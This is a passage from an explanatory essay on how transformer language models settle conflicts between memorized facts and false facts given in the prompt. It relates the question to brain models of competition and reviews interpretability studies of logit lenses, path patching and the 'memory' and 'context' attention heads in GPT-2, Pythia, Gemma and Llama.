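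Some indirect evidence suggests that models use inhibition when it is easy to learn. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that can give negative weights to the possible senses of the words in its context, and a learned number sets the strength of this inhibition. Starting values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all moved to between 0.66 and 0.75 after 8,000 training steps. In a run of 20,000 steps, the strength rose from 0.5 to 0.85 and was still rising at the end. However, this model has a built-in route for inhibition, and an ordinary transformer might not learn an equivalent.

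Other designers have built competition into the network. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) replaces the softmax in attention with a circuit in which the strongest signal silences the rest. Pollard and Shapiro (2020), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Interference with Biased Competition*, applied Desimone's theory to a non-transformer network that answers questions about images. The question determined which units to switch off, and a normalization step then imitated competition among the rest. This is, as they wrote, a "considerably simplified" version of the theory, because attention in the brain rarely switches off the response to an unattended stimulus.

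### Layer normalization

Most transformers rescale the residual stream vector before each attention or MLP layer reads it, and again before the final output matrix. In *layer normalization*, the model subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama models use a variant that skips the subtraction. Yang and Wang compare layer normalization with divisive normalization in the brain, but note that biological neurons may have no plausible way to compute a standard deviation.

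The divisor, S, grows with the size of the vector. When copying heads write strongly in favor of Rome, they usually make the vector larger, which shrinks the contribution of everything else in it. If S grows by 10%, a centered logit of 13 for Paris drops to about 11.8, and one of 10 for some third city drops to about 9.1. This is the closest thing in a transformer to a divisor shared by all the answers. It lowers the losing answer's logit even though no component has read Rome or written against Paris. Like any shared divisor, it can't change which answer is ahead at that point.

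Rushing and Nanda studied what happens in reverse, when an experimenter removes an attention head. They derived the change in an answer's logit as

change = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct contribution)

where S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it. Suppose that the head contributed only to Rome, and that without it the divisor shrinks enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.05. The second term is then zero for Paris, but a logit of 13 still rises by 0.65. It looks as if Rome had been inhibiting Paris, when in fact the vector just got smaller.

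This effect is common. Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most to the right answer. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Another head had no later component that could respond to its removal, yet replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised the logit of the right answer, which the head had been supporting.

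### Layers and time

The table matches the parts of the brain models to their nearest counterparts in a transformer.

| Brain models | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Activity for an option | Centered logit of an answer |
| Input to an option | What heads and MLPs write in its favor |
| Leak | A component that reads an answer and writes against it |
| Mutual inhibition | Components that read one answer and write against the other |
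| Shared divisor | Layer normalization, and softmax within a single head |
| Top-down bias | Words in the prompt, such as an instruction |
| Time | Layers |
| Decision threshold | None: the answer comes after the last layer |
| Noise | None until software samples a token |

The match between layers and time is the weakest of these. An accumulator can run for as long as needed, but GPT-2 small has only 12 layers. According to Geva and colleagues, a model extracts a remembered fact only in its later layers, so few layers remain in which another component could respond to Paris.

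Each layer of a standard transformer also has its own weights, so k and w can change from layer to layer and even switch sign. Yang and Wang explain that a recurrent network, whose units feed back into themselves, is equivalent to a stack of layers that all have the same weights. The accumulator's stable states come from applying one rule repeatedly, so there is no general reason to expect them in a transformer.

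A transformer also has no feedback within a single pass. Layer 20 can respond to what layer 15 wrote, but it can't affect layer 15. If support for Rome arrives in the last layer, no later layer can react to it. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022) recounts David Mumford's observation that a cortical region that sends signals forward to another almost always receives signals back from it. Biased competition in the brain relies on these feedback connections to deliver the top-down bias.

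The lack of repeated rounds may matter less than it seems, because one step can imitate the result of many. Gao and colleagues' version of attention includes a step that raises each weight to a high power and then divides by the total, which they compare to neurons inhibiting each other until one wins. With a power of 15, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.998 and 0.002. However, they justify the arrangement of their steps mainly by training stability and only secondarily by its resemblance to the brain.

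Noise is another difference between brain circuits and transformers. *Winner-Take-All as Basic Probabilistic Inference Unit of Neuronal Circuits* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a model circuit in which several neurons compete through one shared inhibitory neuron. At any moment, each neuron's chance of firing follows a softmax of the neurons' voltages, so even the weakest one sometimes fires. Another part of the brain would have to count spikes for a few hundred milliseconds to recover the probabilities. A transformer computes its softmax once, and the same prompt produces the same logits every time, apart from rounding. If a model alternates between answers, as the neurons recorded by Li and colleagues seemed to, the alternation will appear in its logits across different prompts, not across repeated runs of one prompt.

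Much of this changes when a model generates more than one token. After each pass, software samples a token, adds it to the text and runs the same network again with the same weights. The last layer's output can therefore affect the first layer on the next pass, sampling introduces randomness, and the number of steps isn't fixed. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could alternate between Rome and Paris for hundreds of tokens.

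However, the first layer of the next pass receives the sampled word but not its probability, so its input is the same whether "Rome" barely won or won easily. Later layers can recover some of the lost information by attending to the vectors at earlier positions. Attention heads can also copy the sampled word once it is in the context, which could give an early winner a lasting advantage.

### Testing for inhibition

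Testing whether Rome lowers the centered logit for Paris requires a matched prompt with no rival answer. Deleting the false sentence gives a poor match because it also removes a mention of France that may itself support Paris. A better match is "The capital of France is lovely. What is the capital of France?", which differs from the conflict prompt in one word.

If the logit for Paris is no lower in the conflict prompt, suppression is unlikely, even if the probability of Paris fell. However, the word "Rome" could have also raised the logit for Paris, because both are European capitals, and this could have canceled out any suppression.

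Learned inhibition, divided attention or layer normalization could explain a lower logit for Paris. To separate these causes, an experimenter can run the conflict prompt and remove the support for Rome inside the network. For example, *activation patching* can replace the output of the heads that copy "Rome" with their output on the matched prompt. If Rome was inhibiting Paris, the logit for Paris should rise.

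Suppose the Paris logit rises from 11 to 12.6, and S/S′ is 1.05. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, rescaling accounts for 0.05 × 11 = 0.55 of the rise. The remaining 1.05 is an increase of 1.0 in what the network writes for Paris, measured with the old divisor, multiplied by S/S′. Part of that increase may come from the patched heads, which might attend to "France" instead on the matched prompt. If their own contribution to Paris rose by 0.4, later components account for the other 0.6.

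Only this last part can be evidence of learned inhibition, depending on its source. If a later component contributed −0.6 to Paris before the patch and 0 afterward, it was suppressing Paris. If its contribution rose from 1.0 to 1.6, it was supporting Paris all along, but less when Rome was present. *Path patching* can trace the connection by replacing the signal only along the route from a copying head to one later component.

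Removing a head can also understate inhibition, because later components often make up for the loss. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head contributes 0.5 to a logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. If Rome recovers in this way after the patch, it can keep suppressing Paris. Recovery varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the test needs many prompts.

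Inhibition should also magnify a small bias. An experimenter can add enough support for Rome in a middle layer to raise its logit by 1, hold the divisor fixed, and measure the final logits. If later layers only add their usual contributions, the margin between Rome and Paris shifts by 1. If a later component also subtracts 0.3 from Paris for every unit of support for Rome, the margin shifts by 1.3. A component that responds to support for Rome by adding more of it would have the same effect on the margin, so the experimenter again has to measure the two logits separately.

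Testing the predictions about close contests and stable states requires the logits at every layer. The usual tool is the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final rescaling and output matrix to the residual stream partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers.

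## What happens inside a small model given a false fact?

The logit lens dates from 2020. For the vector x(l) at the last position after layer l, its formula is

logits after layer l = norm(x(l)) × W

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is its output matrix. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this as setting the contributions of all the remaining layers to zero. After the last layer there is nothing left to skip, so the lens gives the model's actual logits.

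Researchers also use the output matrix to calculate what a single head, all of a layer's heads together, or an MLP directly adds to each logit. If the context answer is Google and the memory answer is Apple, a component's push toward the context answer is

push = (amount added to Google's logit) − (amount added to Apple's logit)

A component with a push of 1 shifts the difference between the two logits by 1 in Google's favor. This calculation avoids treating an unfinished vector as finished, but it leaves out indirect effects. A head that adds nothing to either logit may still supply information that a later head needs.

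### Why early layers are hard to read

The logit lens barely works in some models. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token at that position, which is rarely a plausible next word.

The logit lens may misread earlier layers for two reasons. Later layers may add nearly the same vector for every input, and the lens leaves that vector out. The network may also represent the same information differently at different depths, while the output matrix only fits the representation used at the final layer.

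Their alternative, the *tuned lens*, corrects for both:

tuned logits after layer l = norm(A(l) × x(l) + b(l)) × W

The vector b(l) approximates what later layers usually add, and the matrix A(l) maps the layer's representation to the final one. Training adjusts each layer's A and b until the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

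*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) measured how often the top token from the logit lens and from the tuned lens was the correct next token in GPT-2 small. After the first layer, the logit lens was right 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. After the sixth layer, the logit lens was right 8.6% of the time and the tuned lens 16.2%. Both reached 39.0% after the last layer, where they have to agree.

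The two lenses can also give opposite results for the same layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), the top guesses in early layers are mostly rare tokens with the logit lens and mostly very common ones with the tuned lens. With the tuned lens, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the top guesses after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. This could have been an artifact of training the lens on text full of common words, so Gupta and colleagues retrained it with the word "the" counting a thousandth as much. "The" was still the second most frequent guess in early layers. A low logit-lens score for an answer in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has no information about it.

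The tuned lens has its own drawback for studying conflicts. It learns which outputs usually follow from a given vector, so it could show Google ahead before the model has added much support for Google to the vector, because later layers are likely to favor it. Belrose and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on the tuned lens also tended to influence the model's output, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

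### Apple against Google

In 2024, Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to follow both answers through GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, neither of which was a leading model even then. They took their facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one. Each prompt stated the false version and then started the same sentence again:

"Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by"

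They used 10,000 such prompts for each model. Both answers had to be single tokens, and the model was supposed to give the true one when the false sentence was missing.

This format suits a textbook induction head, because "Google" followed the earlier "by". GPT-2 preferred the context answer in 96% of the prompts. In one sentence, the paper gives 96% as the share where the true answer was dominant, but this is a slip, since it gives 4% elsewhere.

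In the early layers of GPT-2, the two answers are strongest at different positions. Apple's logit is highest at the position of the subject, "iPhone". The first MLP roughly doubles the true answer's average logit at the second mention of the subject, from 0.9 to 1.93. Google's logit is highest at the position of the word "Google". In later layers, both answers become strongest at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. This fits the account by Geva and colleagues, in which attention moves information to the last position late in the network.

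At the last position, the logits for the memorized and contextual answers both rise throughout the network. They stay close together until about the fifth layer, after which the contextual answer's logit becomes larger and the gap widens.

In the leaky competing accumulator with strong inhibition, the losing option rises at first and then falls. The average logit for the true answer never falls in this experiment, but suppression is still possible. Apple's logit might have risen further if the prompt had not mentioned Google, and the curves include no matched prompt without a rival answer to test this. They also show raw logits, without subtracting the mean over the vocabulary, so part of the rise may be common to many tokens. The average over 10,000 prompts could also hide a fall in some of them.

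The late separation is easier to trust because the contributions of single layers show the same pattern. In the first five layers, neither the attention heads nor the MLPs push noticeably toward either answer. In the later layers, attention nearly always contributes more than the MLPs. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement and found that attention's push toward the context answer peaked at about 1.3, in layers 7 and 9, while the MLPs' push peaked at about 0.7. The early layers may still matter indirectly, by preparing information that later heads use.

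In the last layer, however, Ortu and colleagues found that the attention heads had a combined push of about −0.8, which favors the true answer. They suggested that factual information might be reaching the last position there, but their own analysis of individual heads points to a different explanation.

### Two heads that push against the copied answer

Only a few of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads account for most of the difference between the two answers. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, the second-to-last layer. The heads that push hardest toward the context answer include L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10. Two heads supply 75% of the push in layer 7, and two supply 65% in layer 9.

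Attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 supply 33% and 37% of the network's total push against the context answer, or about 70% together.

L10H7 and L11H10 mainly attend to "Google" and lower its logit. Under the standard account of recall, heads that favor Apple should instead attend to "iPhone" and extract the name of its maker. On average, L10H7 changes the context answer's logit by −1.13 and L11H10 by −1.05, the lowest values of any heads in the network. Both add less to the true answer's logit than the average head in their layers, so they help Apple only by lowering Google's logit.

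Ortu and colleagues tested these heads in two ways. Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. They then tried making the heads stronger, by multiplying the attention weight from the last position to the false answer:

new weight = α × old weight

The multiplier α acts after the softmax, so it leaves the head's other weights unchanged. With α = 5, a weight of 0.5 becomes 2.5, and that token's contribution to the head's output becomes five times as large. Of the values tested (2, 5, 10 and 100), 5 worked best. Changing only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention weights this way raised its share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, changing the corresponding weights in three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

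The jump to 50% shows that lowering the context answer's logit is enough to reverse many outcomes, even if nothing raises the true answer's logit. It does not show that the model normally resolves conflicts this way, because softmax cannot produce the weight of 2.5 used in the experiment, and the heads' effect at that weight is much larger than they can have on their own. The ablation is a better measure of their normal effect, which determines the answer on about one prompt in thirty.

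The models also gave the true answer more often when it was more similar to the false one. Ortu and colleagues measured similarity with word vectors from a separate program, Word2Vec, and sorted the prompts by similarity into ten groups of a thousand. The effect was strongest in Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in this comparison, which gave the true answer for almost 45% of highly similar pairs. Larger models also gave more true answers than smaller ones when similarity was low.

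They describe this as the model confusing similar words. Another possible explanation is that similar words have similar columns in the output matrix, so a head that promotes one also promotes the other. Suppose copying adds 4 to Google's logit and, because the words are alike, 2 to Apple's. Memory then has to make up a difference of 2, instead of the 4 it would have to make up if the words had nothing in common.

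### Which results survived replication

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam published replications in 2025, and both reproduced the main results for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They also found problems with the prompts.

Dotsinski and colleagues checked what each model predicted without the false sentence. The true answer was GPT-2's top prediction for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia's for 9,137. So for nearly half of its prompts, GPT-2 did not give the true answer from memory. They then built new sets of prompts that met the original requirement and for which the model always gave either the true answer or the context answer. On these, GPT-2 still gave the context answer 95% of the time, and multiplying the attention of the same two heads by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

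More seriously, many prompts contain the true answer. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts are about vehicles or computers, and the true answer is often a manufacturer whose name is part of the product's name, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". In these cases a model can copy the true answer from the subject without recalling anything. The high logit for the true answer at the subject's position, which had looked like evidence of recall, may largely come from such names. For prompts about arts and entertainment, which rarely contain the true answer, neither answer had a high logit at that position.

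In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), Campregher, Chen and colleagues found that the subject contained the true answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. They tested these prompts separately from the rest, multiplying the two heads' attention by 10, which worked slightly better than 5 in their tests. GPT-2 then gave the true answer in 71% of the prompts whose subject contained it, but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Much of the jump to 50% therefore came from prompts in which GPT-2 could copy either answer from the text, without recalling the fact from memory.

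The Pythia results are better evidence for a conflict between memory and context. Only 29% of the Pythia prompts had the true answer in the subject. In the remaining 71%, strengthening the model's three heads still raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

The prompt's wording also affects which answer the model gives. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other words, and also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table gives true answers as a share of all cases in which GPT-2 small gave either the true answer or the context answer.

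| Prompt | Normal attention | Attention × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Review", repeated sentence | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine", repeated sentence | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Assess", repeated sentence | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| "Redefine", question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question instead of repeating the sentence had about as much effect as strengthening the heads. This makes sense if repeating the sentence mostly leads the model to copy the word that came next the first time, since "Google" never followed "Answer:" earlier in the prompt.

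The 94% in the last row is misleading by itself. Among the 4,329 question prompts, strengthening the heads cut the number of context answers from 2,171 to 175. But true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, and in the other 1,403 cases the model gave a third answer. Lowering the score for Google makes every other token in the vocabulary more likely, and Apple becomes the answer only if its score was already close behind.

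Campregher and colleagues also varied the wording of the sentences. When the false statement read "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and the prompt continued with "iPhone was developed by", GPT-2 gave the true answer 22% of the time, compared with 4% in the original format. When both sentences began with "Many people know", it gave the true answer in only 10 of 10,000 cases. The original figure of 96% therefore partly reflects how readily GPT-2 completes a sentence it has just seen, so it is not a general measure of how much the model relies on context.

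Both groups found that the important heads vary with the subject matter. In Pythia, for instance, L24H5 pushes toward the context answer when the answers are places and toward the true answer when they are languages. Its average push over the whole dataset is only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so the head would look irrelevant in an analysis based on averages, even though its effect on individual prompts is often large.

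### A newer model with less specialized heads

Dotsinski and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer than Pythia-6.9B but only slightly larger. It gave the true answer for 15% of the prompts. Under the logit lens, the logits of both answers changed almost not at all in the first 15 layers, and about half of each final logit appeared in the last layer.

One head, L27H20, pushed strongly toward the context answer, while the push toward the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20 had little effect, as did multiplying by five the attention of the two heads that pushed most strongly toward the true answer. At best, these changes raised the share of true answers from 15% to 22%, whereas a similar change in GPT-2 had raised it by more than 40 percentage points.

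There are at least two possible explanations. The competition may be spread over more heads in Llama, so that changing one or two makes little difference, or the logit lens may have picked out the wrong heads. The sudden jump in the last layer is a reason to suspect the lens, because we would see the same jump if the model built up both answers in a form that the output matrix can't read until the last layer converts it. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest trying a tuned lens, which could help separate these explanations. Until someone does, it's unclear whether a small group of heads with this role is typical of language models or a feature of a few older ones.

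### Are they "factual heads"?

L10H7 and L11H10 favor the true answer in these prompts. Ortu and colleagues described them as supporting the factual mechanism, but also reported that they do so by penalizing the copied answer. Because the copied answer was always false, the results don't establish whether the heads penalize it for being false or for being a copy.

Campregher and colleagues tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods or copies in general by putting the true answer in the first sentence: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Because memory and context now agree, strengthening the heads should reduce the number of true answers only if they suppress copies in general.

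Multiplying the heads' attention by 5 reduced GPT-2's share of true answers to below 90%, and multiplying it by 10 reduced the share to below 70%. Pythia's share also fell below 70% with a multiplier of 10, and most of its other outputs were words like "the" and "also". The heads that had favored Apple over Google now suppressed Apple.

The effect on conflict prompts depends on these particular heads. When Campregher and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by a factor of up to 10, the model mostly kept giving the context answer.

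Earlier work on the same two heads suggested that they have a more general role. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, and the sentence contains no false statement. Using path patching, they found that L10H7 and L11H10 both lowered the logit for Mary, and named them "Negative Name Mover Heads". In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) then showed that in ordinary text, L10H7 mainly lowers the logits of tokens that the model already predicts and that appeared earlier in the text.

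The name "factual heads" is therefore misleading, because it describes their effect on the score for a dataset in which every repeated answer is false. Strengthening these heads would not make a model more truthful in general. In a product that pastes accurate documents into the prompt, it would make the model less likely to repeat the correct answer from them. Strong activity in these heads is also poor evidence that a model is contradicting something it learned, because they respond in much the same way when the model repeats something true.

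The correction also changes how the result fits the models of competition. A head that responds to Google by lowering Google's own score acts as a leak, not as mutual inhibition. The suppression in these experiments also falls on the winning answer, which narrows the margin between the two answers. In biased competition, the winner suppresses the loser, which widens the margin.

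## Are there separate attention heads for memory and context?

The competitors in the leaky competing accumulator are x1 and x2, and an experimenter has to be able to change one and observe the effect on the other. In a transformer, the obvious candidates are two sets of attention heads, one that extracts "Paris" from "France" and one that copies "Rome" from the prompt. Researchers have looked for these sets by removing heads or replacing their outputs, and they disagree about how distinct the sets are.

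### Removing a head and replacing a route

The simplest test is ablation, which removes a head's output and puts something else in its place. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) lists zeros, the head's average output over many prompts, and its output on some other prompt as possible replacements. The choice matters because a head may add nearly the same vector to every prompt, and later layers can come to depend on that vector. Replacing it with zeros may therefore damage the prediction even if the head has no information about France.

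Ablation also measures everything that later components do in response to the loss. Path patching isolates one route. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, applied it to prompts about capitals. For the France prompt, with invented logits, it works like this:

1. Clean run. The model processes "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" while software records the output of every head. Rome ends with a logit of 15 and Paris with 13, a margin of 2.
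2. Altered run. The model processes the same prompt with a placeholder for an unknown word instead of "Rome", and the software records every head again.
3. Patched run. The model processes the clean prompt once more. The software holds every head at its clean output except one, which gets its output from the altered run.
4. Measurement. Rome now has a logit of 14.2 and Paris 13.1. The margin has dropped from 2 to 1.1, so this head gets a score of 0.9.

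If an experimenter holds the other heads' outputs fixed, a change to one head can still reach the model's output directly or through the MLPs, but not through another head. To test whether a copying head affects the answer "Paris" through one particular later head, the experimenter lets only that later head's output change and measures the effect of the new output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of routes. A network with two layers, f0 and f1, and a residual stream computes

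output = x + f0(x) + f1(x + f0(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output. To test the route that passes through both layers, the experimenter uses the altered prompt for the last x and the clean prompt for the other three. If the output stays the same, that route doesn't matter for these prompts. It may still matter for others, so the result applies only to the dataset tested.

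One experiment tested the textbook account of induction heads in a small attention-only model. The routes named in that account explained only 28% of what the induction heads contributed to the model's predictions. Adding more routes through the first layer raised this to 49%. So even induction heads, the best-understood type of head, do much that their name doesn't describe.

### Memory heads and context heads

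Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) presented early evidence for separate heads in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, and used prompts that paired 248 countries with false capitals. For 200 of these prompts, they calculated how far each head pushed the output toward the memory answer or the context answer. They then multiplied the value vectors of the most promising heads by a factor α to see which heads changed the model's answers.

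The most successful intervention multiplied the output of a single "memory head", L15H7, by α = −0.7. Across all 62,992 prompts, the share of context answers rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. However, a factor of zero would have removed the head's contribution. At −0.7, a head that normally adds 1 to the logit for Paris subtracts 0.7 instead. The experiment therefore shows that one head can control the answer, but it overstates how much the model normally relies on that head.

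Shifting answers toward memory was harder. Strengthening L15H7 raised the share of memory answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggested that changing attention may not be enough because MLPs also store facts.

They also split L15H7's output weights into their main directions and used the model's output matrix to find the top tokens for each. Many of these tokens were geographical. When they applied the same scaling on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, memory answers and context answers both became less common and invalid answers became more common. L15H7 is probably a geography head that looks like a memory head when the questions are about capitals.

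Jin and colleagues searched more widely, in GPT-2 XL (1,200 heads) and GPT-J. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly without the false sentence, so that it had a memorized answer for every prompt. They first set the output of the attention heads or the MLPs to zero over five neighboring layers, at one part of the prompt at a time. The MLPs mattered in early layers, while attention mattered at the last position in middle and late layers. They also applied the output matrix to each layer's attention and MLP outputs. The top token from attention matched the model's final answer far more often than the top token from the MLPs did, mostly in the second half of the network.

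Next, they stopped the last position from attending to chosen words. Blocking the question's relation ("capital of") did the most damage in early to middle layers, blocking its subject ("France") did the most in somewhat later layers, and blocking the words of the false sentence did the most in layers after that. When the model answered from memory, blocking the false city ("Rome") made the memory answer ("Paris") more probable, and blocking the country's name in the false sentence made it less probable. The false sentence therefore also makes "Paris" more probable by mentioning France again.

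Jin and colleagues proposed a three-stage account much like the one Geva and colleagues gave for ordinary recall: enrichment, transfer to the last position, and extraction. In their account, the conflict arises in the third stage, when some heads bring in the memorized answer and others bring in the contextual one. They called these memory heads and context heads, and suggested that the two roles may be "mutually exclusive".

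A model can produce the same answer by a different mechanism. When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it now copied that answer from the prompt instead of extracting it from the country's name.

Jin and colleagues then used path patching to rank the heads and pruned those that pushed toward the unwanted answer, by setting their outputs to zero. They did this in eight models, the largest of which were Pythia-12B and Llama-2-13B. On prompts about capitals, pruning raised the average use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the average use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%, depending on which heads they removed. Pruning heads chosen on capitals also had some effect on other questions. In GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of memory answers from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents.

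For pruning to work this well, it seems the heads must form two separate sets, but the ranking can't confirm that they do. Suppose a head adds 3 to Rome and 2 to Paris, and still adds 2 to Paris when a placeholder replaces "Rome". Path patching gives it a score of 3, the same as a head that copies Rome and does nothing else. But pruning the first head would also remove the 2 it adds to Paris.

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* also reports two specialized groups, "in-context heads" and "parametric heads", in models that answer questions from retrieved text. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) measures the separation more directly, by ranking heads on tasks that need the prompt and again on tasks that need memory, then comparing the two lists. The top 2% of each list had no heads in common in either Qwen2.5-1.5B or Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap was 21% in Qwen and 16%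 in Llama for the top 10%, and 22% and 19% for the top 20%.

If the lists were random, they would share about 10% of their members for the top 10% of heads and about 20% for the top 20%. The actual overlap is somewhat above chance for the top 10% and about at chance for the top 20%, so a head's importance for one kind of task is apparently a poor predictor of its importance for the other. If heads specialized in one source and avoided the other, the overlap would be well below chance.

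### Heads that change sides

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) argue that the most influential heads serve both memory and context at once, and that the prompt determines which role is visible. This is the main challenge to the idea that each head serves only one of the two. They analyzed Gemma, a small Google model, using prompts about capitals that contained no false statement, a single false sentence, or a whole paragraph supporting the false answer.

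One experiment removed the attention heads or the MLP of each of the 26 layers in turn. Nearly every removal made the memory answer less probable when there was no false statement, but more probable with the false paragraph. Only seven removals, those of one MLP and six attention layers, made the memory answer more probable in all three conditions.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Li and colleagues measured probabilities. Gemma gave the right capital 94.1% of the time without a false statement and 1.1% of the time with the paragraph. Any damage tends to lower a probability near one and raise a probability near zero, whatever the damaged component was doing.

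They also tested single heads, and listed the four whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer when the prompt had one false sentence. When the prompt had a false paragraph instead, removing two of these heads still increased that probability, but by less, while removing either of the other two decreased it. Removing head 3 in layer 9 changed the probability by +0.13 with the sentence and −0.17 with the paragraph, and removing head 5 in layer 13 changed it by +0.11 and −0.13. General damage could also explain part of this reversal, but it can't easily explain why the effect of removing the first two heads did not reverse. Measuring logits and comparing these heads with random ones would show how much of the reversal general damage doesn't explain.

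The effects of several heads also failed to add up. Li and colleagues ranked the heads whose removal made the memory answer more probable in the face of a false paragraph, and then removed several at a time:

| Heads removed | Probability of the memory answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Removing any one of the ten heads helped, but removing all ten worked less well than removing three. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, and so may change what they do. Path patching can't detect this because it holds the other heads fixed while scoring each one, whereas pruning lets them change. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a paper on how words in the prompt distract models, similarly criticizes earlier work for testing heads in isolation.

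Li and colleagues also constructed a small transformer in which one head has to do both jobs. It has two layers with one head each, and it can both recall facts and copy from the prompt. The first head marks each token with the token before it. The second head can attend to "France" and write "Paris", or use the mark to find "Rome" and copy it. When the prompt offers both, the memory answer wins if

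e^C2 × C4 > e^C1 × C3

where C1 and C2 are the head's attention scores for "Rome" and "France", and C3 and C4 are how strongly it writes "Rome" and "Paris" when it attends to them. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training produces such a head.

Suppose C1 = 2, C2 = 1, C3 = 1 and C4 = 2, and ignore all other words. The head puts 0.73 of its attention on "Rome" and 0.27 on "France", so it adds 0.73 to Rome and 0.54 to Paris. Without "Rome" in the prompt, it would have added 2 to Paris, so including "Rome" reduces the amount it adds to Paris by nearly three quarters.

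The small model also shows that the effect of removing one head can depend on whether another has already been removed. Removing either head alone stops the copying, so both look like context heads. However, once the first head is gone, the second attends to "France" instead of "Rome" and outputs "Paris", so removing the second head as well eliminates the memorized answer.

To avoid this, Li and colleagues run the model twice. They first choose about five heads to strengthen or reverse, using four example prompts, and reject any head that does harm in one of the conditions. In the first run they save those heads' outputs. In the second run they compute

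new output = current output + α × saved output

with a positive α for heads that favor the wanted answer and a negative α for heads that oppose it. The correction therefore uses what each head did on the original prompt, even if earlier corrections have changed its behavior by the time the second run reaches it.

The table shows the share of correct memory answers, averaged over six kinds of facts. "One run" uses the same approach but changes the heads directly, without using saved outputs.

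| Method | Gemma, no conflict | Gemma, sentence | Gemma, paragraph | Llama-2-7B, no conflict | Llama-2-7B, sentence | Llama-2-7B, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Pruning | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| One run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

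Using two runs also worked best, on average, for making models follow the prompt. Across five datasets where the prompt contained the desired answer, it raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy from 34.9% to 66.6%, while pruning raised it to 51.9%.

The "no conflict" columns help show whether memory heads and context heads overlap. If context heads only copy from the context, a model should be able to recall facts without them. Pruning them lowered ordinary recall by only about two percentage points in Llama-2-7B, but by 17 points in Gemma, where recall of book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. The heads pruned from Gemma were evidently also helping to recall memorized facts. The amount of overlap seems to vary between models, so neither "mutually exclusive" nor "both at once" is likely to be right for all of them.

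### Two examples, or two memories

Researchers have since applied the same tools to conflicts other than those between memory and context. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies conflict between examples in the prompt. A model sees several worked examples of an unknown arithmetic operation and has to apply it to a new case, but one example follows a different rule. This bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. When it caused Qwen3-4B to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the bad example's rule 81% of the time.

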